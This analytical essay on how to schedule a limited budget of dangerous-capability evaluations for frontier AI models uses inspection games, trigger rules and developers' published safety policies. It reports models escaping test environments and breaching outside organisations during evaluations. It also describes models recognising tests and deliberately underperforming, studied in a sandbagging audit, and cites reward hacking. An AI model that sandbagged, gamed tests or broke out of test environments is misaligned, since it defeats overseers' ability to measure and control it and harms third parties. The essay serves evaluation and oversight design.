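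Holding back some questions limits the damage but makes each test less precise. Suppose a tester has 100 secret tasks and uses 25 new ones in each of four evaluations. If a model solves half the tasks, each score has a standard error of 10 percentage points, compared with 5 points if the tester used all 100 at once. A software flaw bought for a cyber test may also stop being secret while it is held back, because the software's maker can learn of it and issue a fix.

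**Access windows** fit the no-recall assumption best, at least for outside evaluators. Evaluators who miss a pre-release window may be able to test the public version, but it can have stronger safeguards, and the results come too late to affect the release. Because the developer still has the original model, a contract could give evaluators the right to test it later, so that missing the window would only delay the test. That right would help many of them more than a better trigger rule.

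**Time in use** is also irreversible. Delaying a test may leave an untested model with a dangerous capability in use, whereas a trader who waits still has the money. A later test can stop further harm but can't undo harm already done. Overshoot is meant to measure this loss, so the loss belongs to the threshold problem and not to one-way trading. Axios reports that Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that a misaligned model could also do harm before release, during training or internal tests. If he is right, a schedule that starts just before release misses part of the dangerous period.

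Whether a **release** can be undone depends on how the developer publishes the model. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can add safeguards or withdraw the model after a bad result, so a late test still has some value. Once the weights are public, testers can return to the model at any time (perfect recall), but a test can no longer affect the decision to publish. The rules without a fallback therefore apply to that decision, and the tester should run the first evaluation immediately.

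### When the test itself does harm

Unlike a currency trade, an evaluation can damage other people's computers. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, during a safety test. Axios cites the breach as evidence that some of the riskiest behaviour can emerge during testing before release. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during evaluations it had misconfigured.

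These incidents point to a further risk that grows with the quality of the test. Strong elicitation gives a model better tools, more time and fewer restrictions, all of which make an escape from the test environment more harmful. A weaker test would be safer to run but more likely to miss the capability. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that tighter isolation, monitoring and earlier testing all help but don't solve the underlying problem.

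The expected harm from running an evaluation can be added to its cost. The best number of tests on the running scale was 2√h, where h is the harm of one doubling of overshoot divided by the cost of one evaluation. If the risk of an incident doubles the effective cost of each evaluation, h might fall from 4 to 2, which lowers the best number from four to about three. The reduction is modest because fewer tests also leave dangerous models undetected for longer. Spending the money on better isolation may be better than dropping a test, especially if it makes several later tests safer.

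Incidents can also end the opportunity to test. In August, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September, after further incidents, OpenAI announced a pause in training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. In the search model, access ends regardless of what the tester does, but here a test can end it, possibly for other testers too.

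A tester loses little by waiting out a halt in evaluations if the developer also pauses training and use, because capability then stops changing. If only the evaluations stop, capability can keep rising unseen, and the overshoot grows just as it would after a missed test. An agreement on halts should therefore require a developer that suspends outside testing of a model to limit the model's further training and use as well.

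Because testing may be halted, a tester with several evaluations planned for one model should first run those that need no outside connections, such as a biological knowledge test, and leave the cyber exercise until the isolation has passed its checks. The tester will then already have the other results if the exercise goes wrong.

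## When developers or models respond to the schedule

Worst-case guarantees don't cover a developer that changes its plans because of the tests, or a model that performs differently when it recognises a test. The calculations for testing schedules below are also new, but they are based on an inspection game with a published solution.

A worst-case path makes the tester's ratio as bad as possible, regardless of the effect on the developer. Real developers want an early release, revenue and a good test result, so they may do less harm than the worst case. Stopping all progress just below a trigger of 4 would hurt the tester badly, but few developers would give up a year's work to do it.

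But a developer can also respond to the rule itself. Suppose a public trigger of 4 leads a company to keep the model it shows to testers at level 3.9 and use stronger ones only internally. The visible path peaks at 3.9 and the tester gets the fallback of 1, so the ratio is 3.9, within the guaranteed 4. The guarantee offers little reassurance here, because the trigger caused the low peak. The competitive ratio doesn't account for how a different rule would have changed the path.

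### What the other side can see

Random rules also depend on secrecy, because their guarantees assume an oblivious adversary, who can't see the random choices. *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms* (Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues, 1994) distinguishes two kinds of adaptive adversary, both of which see each choice before deciding how the path continues. The "online" adversary must make its own decisions as it goes, while the "offline" one can make them at the end, with hindsight. The paper proves that randomness doesn't help against the offline adversary, because if a random rule guarantees some ratio against it, a deterministic rule exists that guarantees the same ratio.

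In the running example, flipping a coin to decide whether to test now helps only if the path can't respond to the outcome. Suppose the level is 4 and the path will either end there or jump to 16. If the path was fixed in advance, the tester averages 10 when it reaches 16 and 2.5 when it ends at 4, so the best possible result is 1.6 times the tester's average in both cases. An opponent who sees the coin first can end the path if the tester waits and let it climb if the tester tests. The best possible result is then always 4 times what the tester gets, the same as with the fixed trigger.

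A leaked trigger is even worse. The best random rule has an average ratio of 2.38 while its trigger stays secret. If the opponent learns the trigger before the path moves, it can either stop the path just below the trigger or let it climb to 16, and the tester loses a factor of about 7.4 on average. Dividing the budget involves no random draw, so its guarantee of 2.38 holds even if a developer watches the tester spend every hour. A tester who uses random dates should draw each one as late as possible.

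### The inspection game

Game theory better models an opponent with aims. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) traces sequential inspection games to work by Dresher and Kuhn on arms-reduction treaties, which one side might secretly violate. In Dresher's 1962 game, an inspector has k inspections for n periods, and the other side can commit at most one violation. The violator sees each inspection as it happens. An inspection always detects a violation in the same period but never an earlier one.

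For AI, a period could be a quarter. A violation could mean using a model above an agreed threshold inside the company for one quarter without the agreed safeguards. The developer gains 1 if it gets away with this, loses 1 if the regulator catches it, and gets 0 if it complies throughout. Write V(n, k) for the developer's expected gain when both sides play as well as they can. With no tests left, V is 1. With a test for every remaining quarter, V is 0. In between, the developer's gain depends on what both sides do in the current quarter:

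| | Developer complies now | Developer violates now |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator tests now | V(n − 1, k − 1) | −1 |
| Regulator saves the test | V(n − 1, k) | 1 |

Each side has to randomise, because the other could exploit a predictable choice. The regulator tests with the probability p that makes violating now and waiting equally attractive:

$$1 - 2p = p\,V(n-1,\,k-1) + (1-p)\,V(n-1,\,k)$$

With two quarters and one test, V(1, 0) = 1 and V(1, 1) = 0, so the equation becomes 1 − 2p = p. The regulator should test in the first quarter with probability 1/3, and the developer's expected gain is also 1/3. Testing in the first quarter with probability 1/2 would be a mistake, because the developer could wait and, if the regulator had used its only test, violate safely in the second quarter.

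Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, solves the game for any number of periods and inspections. He also lets the penalty for a caught violation be b times the gain from a successful one. For a single violation, his formula gives

$$V(n,k) = \frac{\binom{n-1}{k}}{\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,b^{\,k-i}}$$

With b = 1, this matches the value of 1/3 found above. For four quarters, the developer's expected gain is:

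| Secret tests in four quarters | No penalty (b = 0) | Penalty equal to the gain (b = 1) | Penalty four times the gain (b = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the regulator announces the dates, the gain stays at 1 until every quarter has a test, because the developer uses a quarter without one. Keeping the dates secret makes even a single test useful. The penalty matters as much as the number of tests, since two tests with a penalty of 4 deter almost as well as three with a penalty of 1.

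With one test and b = 1, the best plan gives each of the first three quarters a 20% chance and the last quarter 40%. The extra weight on the last quarter keeps the developer from waiting until the test has been used. Von Stengel also shows that the regulator's best probabilities stay the same if the developer may violate several times, as long as the penalty is proportional to the gain. A regulator therefore doesn't need to know whether it has already missed a violation.

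### Announcing the odds but not the date

A regulator can publish its test probabilities and commit to them while keeping the dates secret. Von Stengel calls this "inspector leadership" and imagines a roulette wheel that both sides can verify. When the odds are binding, the developer has no reason to violate as long as a test remains. This helps the regulator because its aim is compliance, so even a caught violation is bad for it. Suppose there are two quarters and one test, b is 1, and a caught violation is half as bad for the regulator as an uncaught one. The regulator's expected loss is then 2/3 without a binding commitment and 1/3 with one.

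The developer can still violate once the tests have run out. Von Stengel suggests, as a possible extension, that a treaty could fix an overall frequency of inspections instead of a number. Suppose the regulator draws a lottery every quarter, with the same probability p of a test whatever happened before. A violation then gains nothing on average if

$$p = \frac{1}{1+b}$$

With a penalty of 4, a 20% chance of a test each quarter is enough to leave the developer with no expected gain. This averages only 0.8 tests a year, whereas a fixed budget of one test leaves a gain of 0.38. However, there is an 18% chance that four quarters will require more than one test, and the regulator must be able to pay for the extra tests. A reserve shared across several developers would make this easier to afford. Without any penalty, the regulator would have to test every quarter.

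The game probably exaggerates the value of surprise. It assumes that a violation leaves no trace, but usage logs or stored models could show what the developer was running months earlier. If they do, one announced review at the end of the year can catch a violation from any quarter, although the harm may already have happened. The game also assumes that the developer wants to commit a violation and that tests never miss anything.

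### Which kind of schedule suits which aim

Announced test dates do less harm when the aim is to catch a threshold crossing that the developer can't hide or reverse. The guarantee for equally spaced tests already covers a crossing just after a test, so a developer that times the crossing that way can't make the overshoot worse. With tests at every doubling, the worst overshoot is still a factor of 2.

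Shifting the whole schedule by a secret random amount lowers the average overshoot to about 1.44 for any crossing point. But the first test reveals the shift, and the developer can then predict all later tests. Tests that stay unpredictable leave long gaps by chance. If they occur at a constant rate averaging one per doubling, the average overshoot is about 3.3, with a 14% chance of exceeding 4. A tester should accept those gaps only if a developer who knew the test date could hide something on that date.

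*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) finds the same tension in a model of a company that cares about its reputation for quality. Announced dates encourage "window dressing", where the company works hard before an inspection and relaxes afterwards. If the regulator mainly wants to keep the company working, random inspections at a constant rate are best. If the regulator mainly wants information, periodic reviews are best, because a random inspection may come too soon after the last one to reveal much.

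When both aims matter, the best policy starts with a quiet period after each inspection. When this period ends, the regulator immediately inspects some companies and puts the rest into a pool for random inspection. An institute that tests several developers could do the same, although it would have to end the quiet period early if a company trained a much stronger model. The split also suggests measuring capability on regular dates and checking on random dates that safeguards are still in place.

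Fixed dates can even be best for compliance if companies report their own problems. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) studies a regulator that wants a company both to comply and to disclose lapses. It finds that predictable inspections achieve the highest compliance, with the inspection cycle suspended while the company reports a lapse. This matters for AI because a developer will often discover a threshold crossing before any outsider does. The result depends on the company having good reason to disclose, which a voluntary agreement may not provide.

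### Who controls the trigger

A rule that ties tests to a proxy avoids the fixed calendar, but it gives influence to whoever produces the proxy.

| Trigger for a full evaluation | Who controls it | How a test could come too late |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar date | Tester | Capability rises faster than expected |
| Number of new models | Developer | The company calls a new model an update |
| Reported effective compute | Developer | The report leaves out better algorithms or later fine-tuning |
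| Company's own benchmark score | Developer | Weak elicitation keeps the score down |
| Institute's private benchmark | Institute, if it has access | The company supplies an older version, or the model recognises the test |

A company can cause any of these delays without lying, because effective compute depends on a judgement about how much a better algorithm should count, and a company that prefers fewer tests can always choose the lower estimate. Reports that are too low by a constant factor delay the first test but leave the later gaps unchanged. Reports that leave out a source of growth are worse. If the omitted improvements account for half of all doublings, a schedule that tests at each reported doubling tests only when the true level has quadrupled, and the worst overshoot rises from 2 to 4.

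Wang and Huang (2026) prove in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* that, under strong assumptions, an AI system optimised against an incomplete evaluation puts too little effort into whatever the evaluation leaves out. Their proof adapts an older economic result about workers who concentrate on tasks their employer can measure. Developers may respond similarly to the triggers for testing. If only training compute triggers a test, developers have more reason to pursue improvements that need little of it.

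*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) says that evaluators may be able to track all the inputs that raise capability, especially if developers have to report them honestly. It also proposes that developers publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and have outside experts review the reasons for them. For a proxy trigger, the developer would have to explain why a low reading means a model is still far from the threshold. The tester could check this explanation by occasionally running a full evaluation while the reading is low.

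### The price of surprise

Surprise tests cost more because experts, computing capacity and secure access must be ready at short notice. If they cost 50% more, a budget for three announced tests covers only two surprise ones. In the four-quarter game with b = 1, the two surprise tests are still much better, because they cut the developer's expected gain to 0.27, while the three announced tests leave it at 1. But surprise has no added benefit if the agency can afford an announced test in every quarter.

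Developers have reasonable arguments for predictable evaluation dates. They can reserve computing power and assign engineers who know the model, which should also improve elicitation. They can also plan a release around the test and have time to protect trade secrets. A surprise evaluation during a launch could be rushed and not very informative.

A full evaluation that takes 20 business days also stops being a surprise on its first day, and a developer could switch off an internal system within hours. It may be better to make only the first step a surprise. On a random date, the developer would have to preserve the strongest model in use, together with its logs, and the full evaluation of that copy could follow on an agreed date. This keeps most of the deterrent while meeting many of the developers' objections. However, someone, such as an evaluator working inside the developer, would have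 to be able to confirm that it preserved the right model.

All of this assumes that the tester can insist on access. Under a voluntary agreement, the developer can postpone a surprise visit or end the arrangement, so it has the final say over the date. The agreement should therefore treat a refusal as a failed test and specify the consequences, such as requiring the developer to apply stronger safeguards until the evaluation takes place. If the developer won't accept that condition, announced tests with good access are probably worth more than surprise tests it can decline.

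### When the model recognises the test

Keeping the test date secret hides the test from the developer's managers but not from the model. The model responds to the content of the task, which may look artificial whatever the date. If it then performs worse than it could, the tester will underestimate its capability.

Models can often tell tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models transcripts of both and asked them which were tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest did best. The study prompted the models to make this judgment and did not examine whether they make it unprompted or act on it.

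The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. It also cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test. In the search problem, that evaluator used up an evaluation and learned little from it. Li and colleagues add that recognition can also inflate results, since a model may use its knowledge of a test to cheat.

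A systematic error of this kind can't be averaged away. Suppose a model's measured level in a certain kind of test is always a fraction u of its true level. If the tester evaluates each time the true level grows by a factor of g, the worst overshoot is

$$\frac{g}{u}$$

With tests at every doubling and u = 0.5, the worst overshoot is 4. Running twice as many tests of the same kind lowers it to 2.83, and no number of them can guarantee less than 2. Raising u from 0.5 to 0.8 at the original frequency lowers it to 2.5, so better elicitation reduces the worst overshoot more here than doubling the number of tests.

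Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested how well evaluators can detect deliberate underperformance. One team trained five models, some of which hid their abilities in certain tests, and another team had to identify which ones did. The second team classified only one of the five correctly after 160 hours of work without retraining the models. When it could also train them, it classified two correctly.

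Recovering the hidden ability was easier than detecting the deception. Training on a single correct example of the task restored full performance in every model that was deliberately underperforming, while changing the prompts was unreliable. The training sometimes improved honest models too, which made it harder to tell which models had been deliberately underperforming. This matters less to a tester who only wants to know what a model can do, because the higher score is the relevant one either way.

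This result supports spending part of the budget on fine-tuning access, even if it means fewer evaluations. But Taylor and colleagues trained their models to underperform, and they warn that models that underperform to serve their own goals may resist fine-tuning more. The tests also had clear right answers. Training on other tasks did not restore performance, so the method needs a correct example of the dangerous task itself, which may not exist for a capability beyond human experts.

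Testers can take a cheaper precaution before a full evaluation. The method Li and colleagues developed also measures how easily models recognise a particular benchmark, so a tester could compare several versions of a task and use the least recognisable. A low recognition score would be only weak reassurance, because the measurement depends on how the tester asks. A set of questions that works well for one model can do little better than chance for another.

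Developers and testers should also decide in advance how to treat an evaluation whose result they can't trust. Barnett and Thiergart would halt development if a developer can't justify the assumptions behind its safety case, such as adequate elicitation. A milder rule would treat an unreliable result as a missed test and require the safeguards for the next level until a better evaluation is possible. This would at least give the developer a reason to provide the access a better evaluation needs.

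## Rules now in use, and a schedule for four evaluations

AI companies publish their own rules for when to evaluate a model, and laws in the European Union and California add requirements. Early rules often scheduled tests by a growth factor, such as every doubling of effective compute. Current rules mostly require an evaluation at a particular event, usually a release, and some add a deadline in months. None of these rules covers how to spread four full evaluations over a year, so the schedules below are new calculations.

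### What triggers an evaluation today

Anthropic schedules its evaluations mainly by the calendar. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must include capability evaluations of all public models and any internal model that adds significantly to certain risks. A new release doesn't automatically require a new report, but Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if the model is "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of concluding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

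OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties evaluations to events. It covers every frontier model the company plans to release and any internal agent that substantially advances the frontier. Publishing a model's weights or letting customers fine-tune it can also require new tests, as can a small update that turns out unexpectedly capable. If forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, OpenAI also tests a checkpoint during development.

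OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes reviews at more stages. The company now evaluates models and safeguards in research, in internal use and at release, and a model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. This partly addresses Hobbhahn's concern that a model could do harm before anyone outside the company uses it.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. For later versions, the company runs a quicker check after each round of post-training, the training that follows a model's main training run. It repeats the full assessment if the new version is materially more capable and the gain could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

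OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company applies the EU's code of practice and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. Models in its scope undergo evaluations before deployment. For its most capable models under the EU rules, OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the report on each model's risks. It can skip the update if capabilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code. The six-month deadline can therefore pass without a full evaluation. If OpenAI skips an update because of a planned release and that release is delayed, the old report could also stay in place longer than intended.

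| Rule | What prompts an assessment | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Three to six months since the last report; a significantly more capable public model or riskier internal one | Calendar and event |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | A planned release, a stronger internal agent, or a major change in how people can use a model | Event |
| Google DeepMind's framework | First release of a new frontier model; a material gain in a later version | Event, with growth judged case by case |
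| OpenAI's framework for EU and Californian rules | Deployment, a six-monthly decision, or a suspected change in risk | Event and calendar |

### From growth factors to releases and reports

Earlier policies were more precise about growth. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compared three companies, found that they typically scheduled evaluations before deployment, during training and after deployment. *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI's promise to evaluate its frontier models "at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs". On the running scale, this puts tests at 2, 4, 8 and 16. The April 2025 framework has no such factor and ties evaluations to deployments instead.

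Anthropic at first required a comprehensive assessment whenever effective compute had grown fourfold or three months of post-training improvements had accumulated. In October 2024 it extended the three months to six because, according to the policy's changelog, the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. Version 3.0 replaced this rule in February 2026 with the current cycle of reports. Google DeepMind's framework has become more specific about the events that prompt an evaluation. In version 2.0, the company said only that it intended to evaluate its most powerful models "regularly", along with any that might show an exceptional gain.

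Anthropic had evidence that its schedule was too tight. In an October 2024 review on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), the company reported that its teams had finished the latest evaluations three days late because they were improving their elicitation. Even so, some tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers.

A longer interval between tests helps only if the tests improve enough. The worst overshoot is again g/u, where g is the factor by which a model's level grows between tests and u is the fraction of that level the tests reveal. If the level doubles every 207 days, as in METR's longest trend, moving from quarterly to half-yearly tests raises g from 1.36 to 1.84. The slower schedule is then better only if its tests reveal at least 1.36 times as much capability. If the level doubles every 89 days, they must reveal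 at least 2.03 times as much. Improvements of that size are possible, since AISI's larger token budget lengthened measured time horizons about sevenfold, but a team that already elicits well has little reason to expect them.

Dropping the growth factor also has a drawback, because a numerical factor automatically brings tests forward when progress speeds up. Anthropic still uses growth to define one of its danger thresholds, which a company crosses if AI progress reaches double its previous rate and automated research is a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example, effective compute would normally grow ninefold in a year, and 81-fold at double the rate. With four evenly spaced tests, effective compute would then grow threefold between tests instead of 1.73-fold. A judgement that a new model is "significantly more capable" can also bring a test forward, but it is much harder for an outsider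 to check than a number.

### How large a safety buffer has to be

A safety buffer starts at the test result that triggers an alarm, which Google DeepMind calls an "alert threshold". The company sets it low enough to trigger the alarm before a model can reach the dangerous level between two assessments. If a model scores just below the threshold, the developer must wait for the next test, run it and install safeguards before the model reaches the dangerous level.

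Let τ be the time between tests, d the duration of a test and s the time needed to install safeguards. If the level doubles every D, the dangerous level must be at least

$$b = 2^{(\tau+d+s)/D}$$

times the alert threshold. Suppose that tests start every 91 days and take 30 days, and safeguards take another 60. With a doubling time of 207 days, the buffer must be a factor of 1.83. With a doubling time of 89 days, it must be 4.09. If the danger begins at level 16, the alert threshold should therefore be about 8.7 in the first case and 3.9 in the second.

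Google DeepMind says it may test more often or change its alert thresholds if progress makes the buffer inadequate. A tester limited to four evaluations can do little except lower the threshold. The framework also lets the company update an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the dangerous level. This is sensible if the first threshold was too cautious, but raising it after every alarm will eventually eliminate the buffer.

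Anthropic's first policy combined tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute with a sixfold buffer. If a model narrowly passed one test, the next would come after a fourfold increase, when effective compute could grow another 1.5-fold before reaching the dangerous level. The company would then have about 121 days to finish the test and install safeguards if effective compute doubled every 207 days, or about 52 days if it doubled every 89.

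The larger problem was showing that the buffer was sixfold. In its review, Anthropic says that evaluations in one area were not explicitly designed to show this, and that its methods couldn't predict a buffer with confidence. The 2024 policy replaced the fixed factor with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect the models. The change was a reasonable response to weak evidence, and it supports Barnett and Thiergart's objection to relying on assumed gaps between a precursor and the danger.

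Companies also act before they have confirmed that a model has crossed a threshold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Astra's preliminary test results in August were strong enough that OpenAI could not rule out the critical level. While it continued testing, the company paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. According to OpenAI's governance framework, the company has treated models as having crossed a threshold in such cases even without direct evidence.

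This precaution doesn't need a numerical buffer, and it works well when a model has passed every available test and the tester can't tell how much further its abilities go. But if poor elicitation makes the model look weak, the company may rule out a capability that the model has. The precaution can also leave little time to prepare. OpenAI addresses this in its Preparedness Framework by starting work on safeguards once a system appears likely to cross a threshold.

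Anthropic faced similar doubts about automated AI research. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold but said ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It had already committed to writing sabotage risk reports for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

### Four evaluations on three paths

Suppose a tester starts at level 1 with four full evaluations for a year of 365 days. The tester sees a reliable proxy for the level every day, and each test gives a correct result at once. Three schedules are available:

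- **Calendar:** test every 91 days.
- **Equal growth:** test at levels 2, 4, 8 and 16.
- **k-search:** test at 2.80, 4.06, 6.19 and 9.83, the triggers that best protect the total value of four runs.

On the slow path, the level doubles every 207 days and reaches 3.4 by the end of the year. On the fast path, it doubles every 89 days and reaches 17.2. On the jump path, it stays at 1 until day 100, when a new model raises it to 8, where it remains. The tester runs at most one evaluation when several triggers are passed at once.

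| Path | Schedule | Levels tested | Runs left | Worst overshoot | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Calendar | 1.36, 1.84, 2.50, 3.38 | 0 | 1.36 | 91 days |
| Slow | Equal growth | 2 | 3 | 2 | 207 days |
| Slow | k-search | 2.80 | 3 | 2.80 | 307 days |
| Fast | Calendar | 2.03, 4.13, 8.38, 17.0 | 0 | 2.03 | 91 days |
| Fast | Equal growth | 2, 4, 8, 16 | 0 | 2 | 89 days |
| Fast | k-search | 2.80, 4.06, 6.19, 9.83 | 0 | 2.80 | 132 days |
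| Jump | Calendar | 1, 8, 8, 8 | 0 | 8 | 82 days |
| Jump | Equal growth | 8 | 3 | 8 | none |
| Jump | k-search | 8 | 3 | 8 | none |

The last two columns cover only crossings that a test finds within the year. On the slow path, the equal-growth schedule runs its only test on day 207. If the danger begins just above level 2, it goes unnoticed for the remaining 158 days, even though three evaluations are left. Saving them makes sense if the tester can use them next year. If they expire, the tester should use at least one at the end of the year.

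Calendar testing looks good on the fast path only because the doubling time of 89 days happens to be close to the 91-day interval. If the level doubled every 60 days, the calendar gaps would widen to a factor of 2.86. The equal-growth schedule would keep its gaps at a factor of 2, but it would use its last run on day 240, at level 16, and the level would then grow another 4.2-fold without a test.

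The k-search triggers again miss late crossings, because on the fast path they use up the budget by day 293, at level 9.83. Even by total value, with each unused run worth 1, they do worse than the calendar on the smooth paths, scoring 5.8 against 9.1 on the slow path and 22.9 against 31.6 on the fast one.

K-search has an advantage over calendar testing when access ends early. Suppose access ends on day 150 of the jump path. The calendar tester has run one test at level 1 and gets the fallback for the other three, for a total of 4. Four runs at level 8 would have been worth 32. The k-search tester gets 11 with one test of the new model, or 25 with the three tests that the trading rule allows. A tester who worries more about losing access than about a late warning therefore has some reason to use k-search, especially if the runs test different dangers.

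No schedule prevents overshoot on the jump path, because no model exists between levels 1 and 8. If the danger begins at level 2, the first possible detection already has an overshoot of 4. A good schedule can only shorten the delay after the jump. But a jump between releases may look gradual inside the company. If the developer saved checkpoints at levels 2 and 4 during training, OpenAI's old rule of testing at every doubling would find a crossing at level 2 without overshoot.

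### Growth or elapsed time, whichever comes first

A mixed rule can combine the strengths of the calendar and equal-growth schedules. Under one such rule, the tester runs an evaluation when the level has doubled since the last test or 91 days have passed, whichever comes first. The worst overshoot is 1.36 on the slow path and 2 on the fast path. On the jump path, the tester evaluates the new model immediately. The tester runs four evaluations on each path.

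But other paths can take more. Every test that the clock triggers uses up at least τ days, and every test that growth triggers uses up a growth factor of at least g. Over a period t, the number of tests is therefore at most

$$\left\lfloor \frac{t}{\tau} \right\rfloor + \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(M/m)}{\ln g} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. For a year and a range from 1 to 16, testing at every doubling or every 91 days can require eight evaluations. The level could stay flat for most of the year, using up four on the calendar, and then double four times in quick succession.

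| Test after growth by a factor of | Or after | Most tests in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 months | 8 |
| 4 | 3 months | 6 |
| 4 | 6 months | 4 |
| 2.52 | 12 months | 4 |
| 2 | no time limit | 4 |

Anthropic's factor of 4 with a six-month limit therefore never requires more than four evaluations on this range. The earlier three-month limit could have required six evaluations. The comparison is approximate because Anthropic counted months of improvements after training, not elapsed time. To guarantee that four evaluations are enough, the tester accepts a worst overshoot of 4 instead of 2 when growth is gradual. If the level could rise 64-fold in a year, even the six-month rule could require a fifth evaluation.

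A tester who wants smaller gaps can accept some risk of running out and keep one evaluation in reserve. Suppose the tester runs an evaluation at every doubling or after 120 days, but only growth can trigger the last one. On the slow path, the evaluations fall on days 120, 240 and 360, with one left over. The worst overshoot rises slightly, from 1.36 to 1.49. On the fast path, growth triggers all four evaluations, as in the equal-growth schedule.

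The reserve helps most when progress changes pace. Suppose two early doublings trigger two runs by day 60 and the level then stalls. The clock triggers a third run on day 180. Without a reserve, it would trigger the fourth and last run on day 300, and none would be left if the level jumped in December.

A long stall followed by rapid growth is harder. In the next table, the level stays at 1 until day 273 and then doubles every 30 days, reaching 8.4 by the end of the year.

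| Rule | Days of tests | Runs left | Growth since the last test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling or 91 days | 91, 182, 273, 303 | 0 | 4.2-fold |
| Doubling or 120 days, with a reserve | 120, 240, 303, 333 | 0 | 2.1-fold |
| Fourfold growth or six months | 182, 333 | 2 | 2.1-fold |
| Doubling only | 303, 333, 363 | 1 | 1.05-fold |

The first rule wastes three evaluations on a model that hasn't changed. The rule with a reserve does better, mostly because of its longer interval, but it also uses its last evaluation before the level reaches 8 on day 363. The tester could delay the last run until after fourfold growth. That run would then happen on day 363 and find any crossing up to level 8, though with an overshoot of up to 4. This version suits a tester who would rather get a late warning than miss a crossing completely.

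The reserve can also replace an evaluation that fails for technical reasons. If a trigger fires when no run is left, the developer's promise to install safeguards can again take the place of the test.

### What developers and regulators can see

The growth part of a mixed rule requires an up-to-date proxy. A developer can check training compute, benchmark scores and internal use every day, and can evaluate a checkpoint before its staff start using the model. A developer with four full evaluations could reasonably run one whenever the proxy has doubled or 120 days have passed since the last, keeping one in reserve. It should apply this rule to its strongest internal model, whether or not it plans to release that model.

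A regulator may see only releases and published reports. Anthropic's Risk Reports can be six months apart, and each can describe the company's models as they were up to 30 days before publication, so a reader's information can be about 213 days old just before the next report. In that time, the level can double on the slow path and grow 5.3-fold on the fast one. Anthropic's separate analyses reduce this delay, but the 30-day deadline for an internal model starts only when the company decides that the model poses significantly greater risks.

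Testing every release doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a developer on the fast path releases a model every 120 days, after using each one internally for 60. If a crossing comes just after the version that the regulator last tested, the next release reveals it 180 days later. The developer's strongest internal model will by then have grown by a factor of

$$2^{180/89} \approx 4.1$$

since the crossing. The same number of evaluations, run on the strongest internal model at each doubling, would limit the overshoot to 2 until the runs were gone.

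Giving evaluators better access can help more than running extra evaluations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi reports that OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026. The four organisations can get access to checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems, as each assessment requires. An evaluator with that access could check whether the company's proxies reflect the pace of progress. But the initial assessments focus on alignment and safeguards, and Apollo's team of six will work inside OpenAI for only four months. Zvi welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of Sam Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

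For a regulator without a permanent presence, the more practical rule is to test after fourfold growth in the agreed proxy or after six months, whichever comes first. The developer would need to give the regulator access to its strongest internal model every six months and notify it promptly whenever the proxy has risen fourfold since the last test. If the notice arrives 30 days late on the fast path, the six-month test comes first and limits the worst overshoot to about 4.1. With a doubling time of 60 days, the same delay would raise the worst overshoot from 4 to about 5.7. The regulator should still test important releases, but should not have to wait for a release to run a test.

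About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside audit of whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. The audit doesn't cover whether the company's risk judgements were right. Outside experts must also review a Risk Report if it covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. OpenAI assesses its own governance framework at least once every 12 months and draws up a plan to correct any failure to follow the EU code.

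An annual audit would be far too slow to catch a crossing, since the level grows 3.4-fold in a year on the slow path and 17-fold on the fast one. But it can show whether a developer kept to its testing rule. The auditor needs dated proxy readings, a list of the models in internal use and the date of every full evaluation. If a developer promised to test at every doubling but its records list consecutive tests at levels 1.9 and 4.5, the level grew 2.4-fold between them, and the developer should have to explain the missing test.
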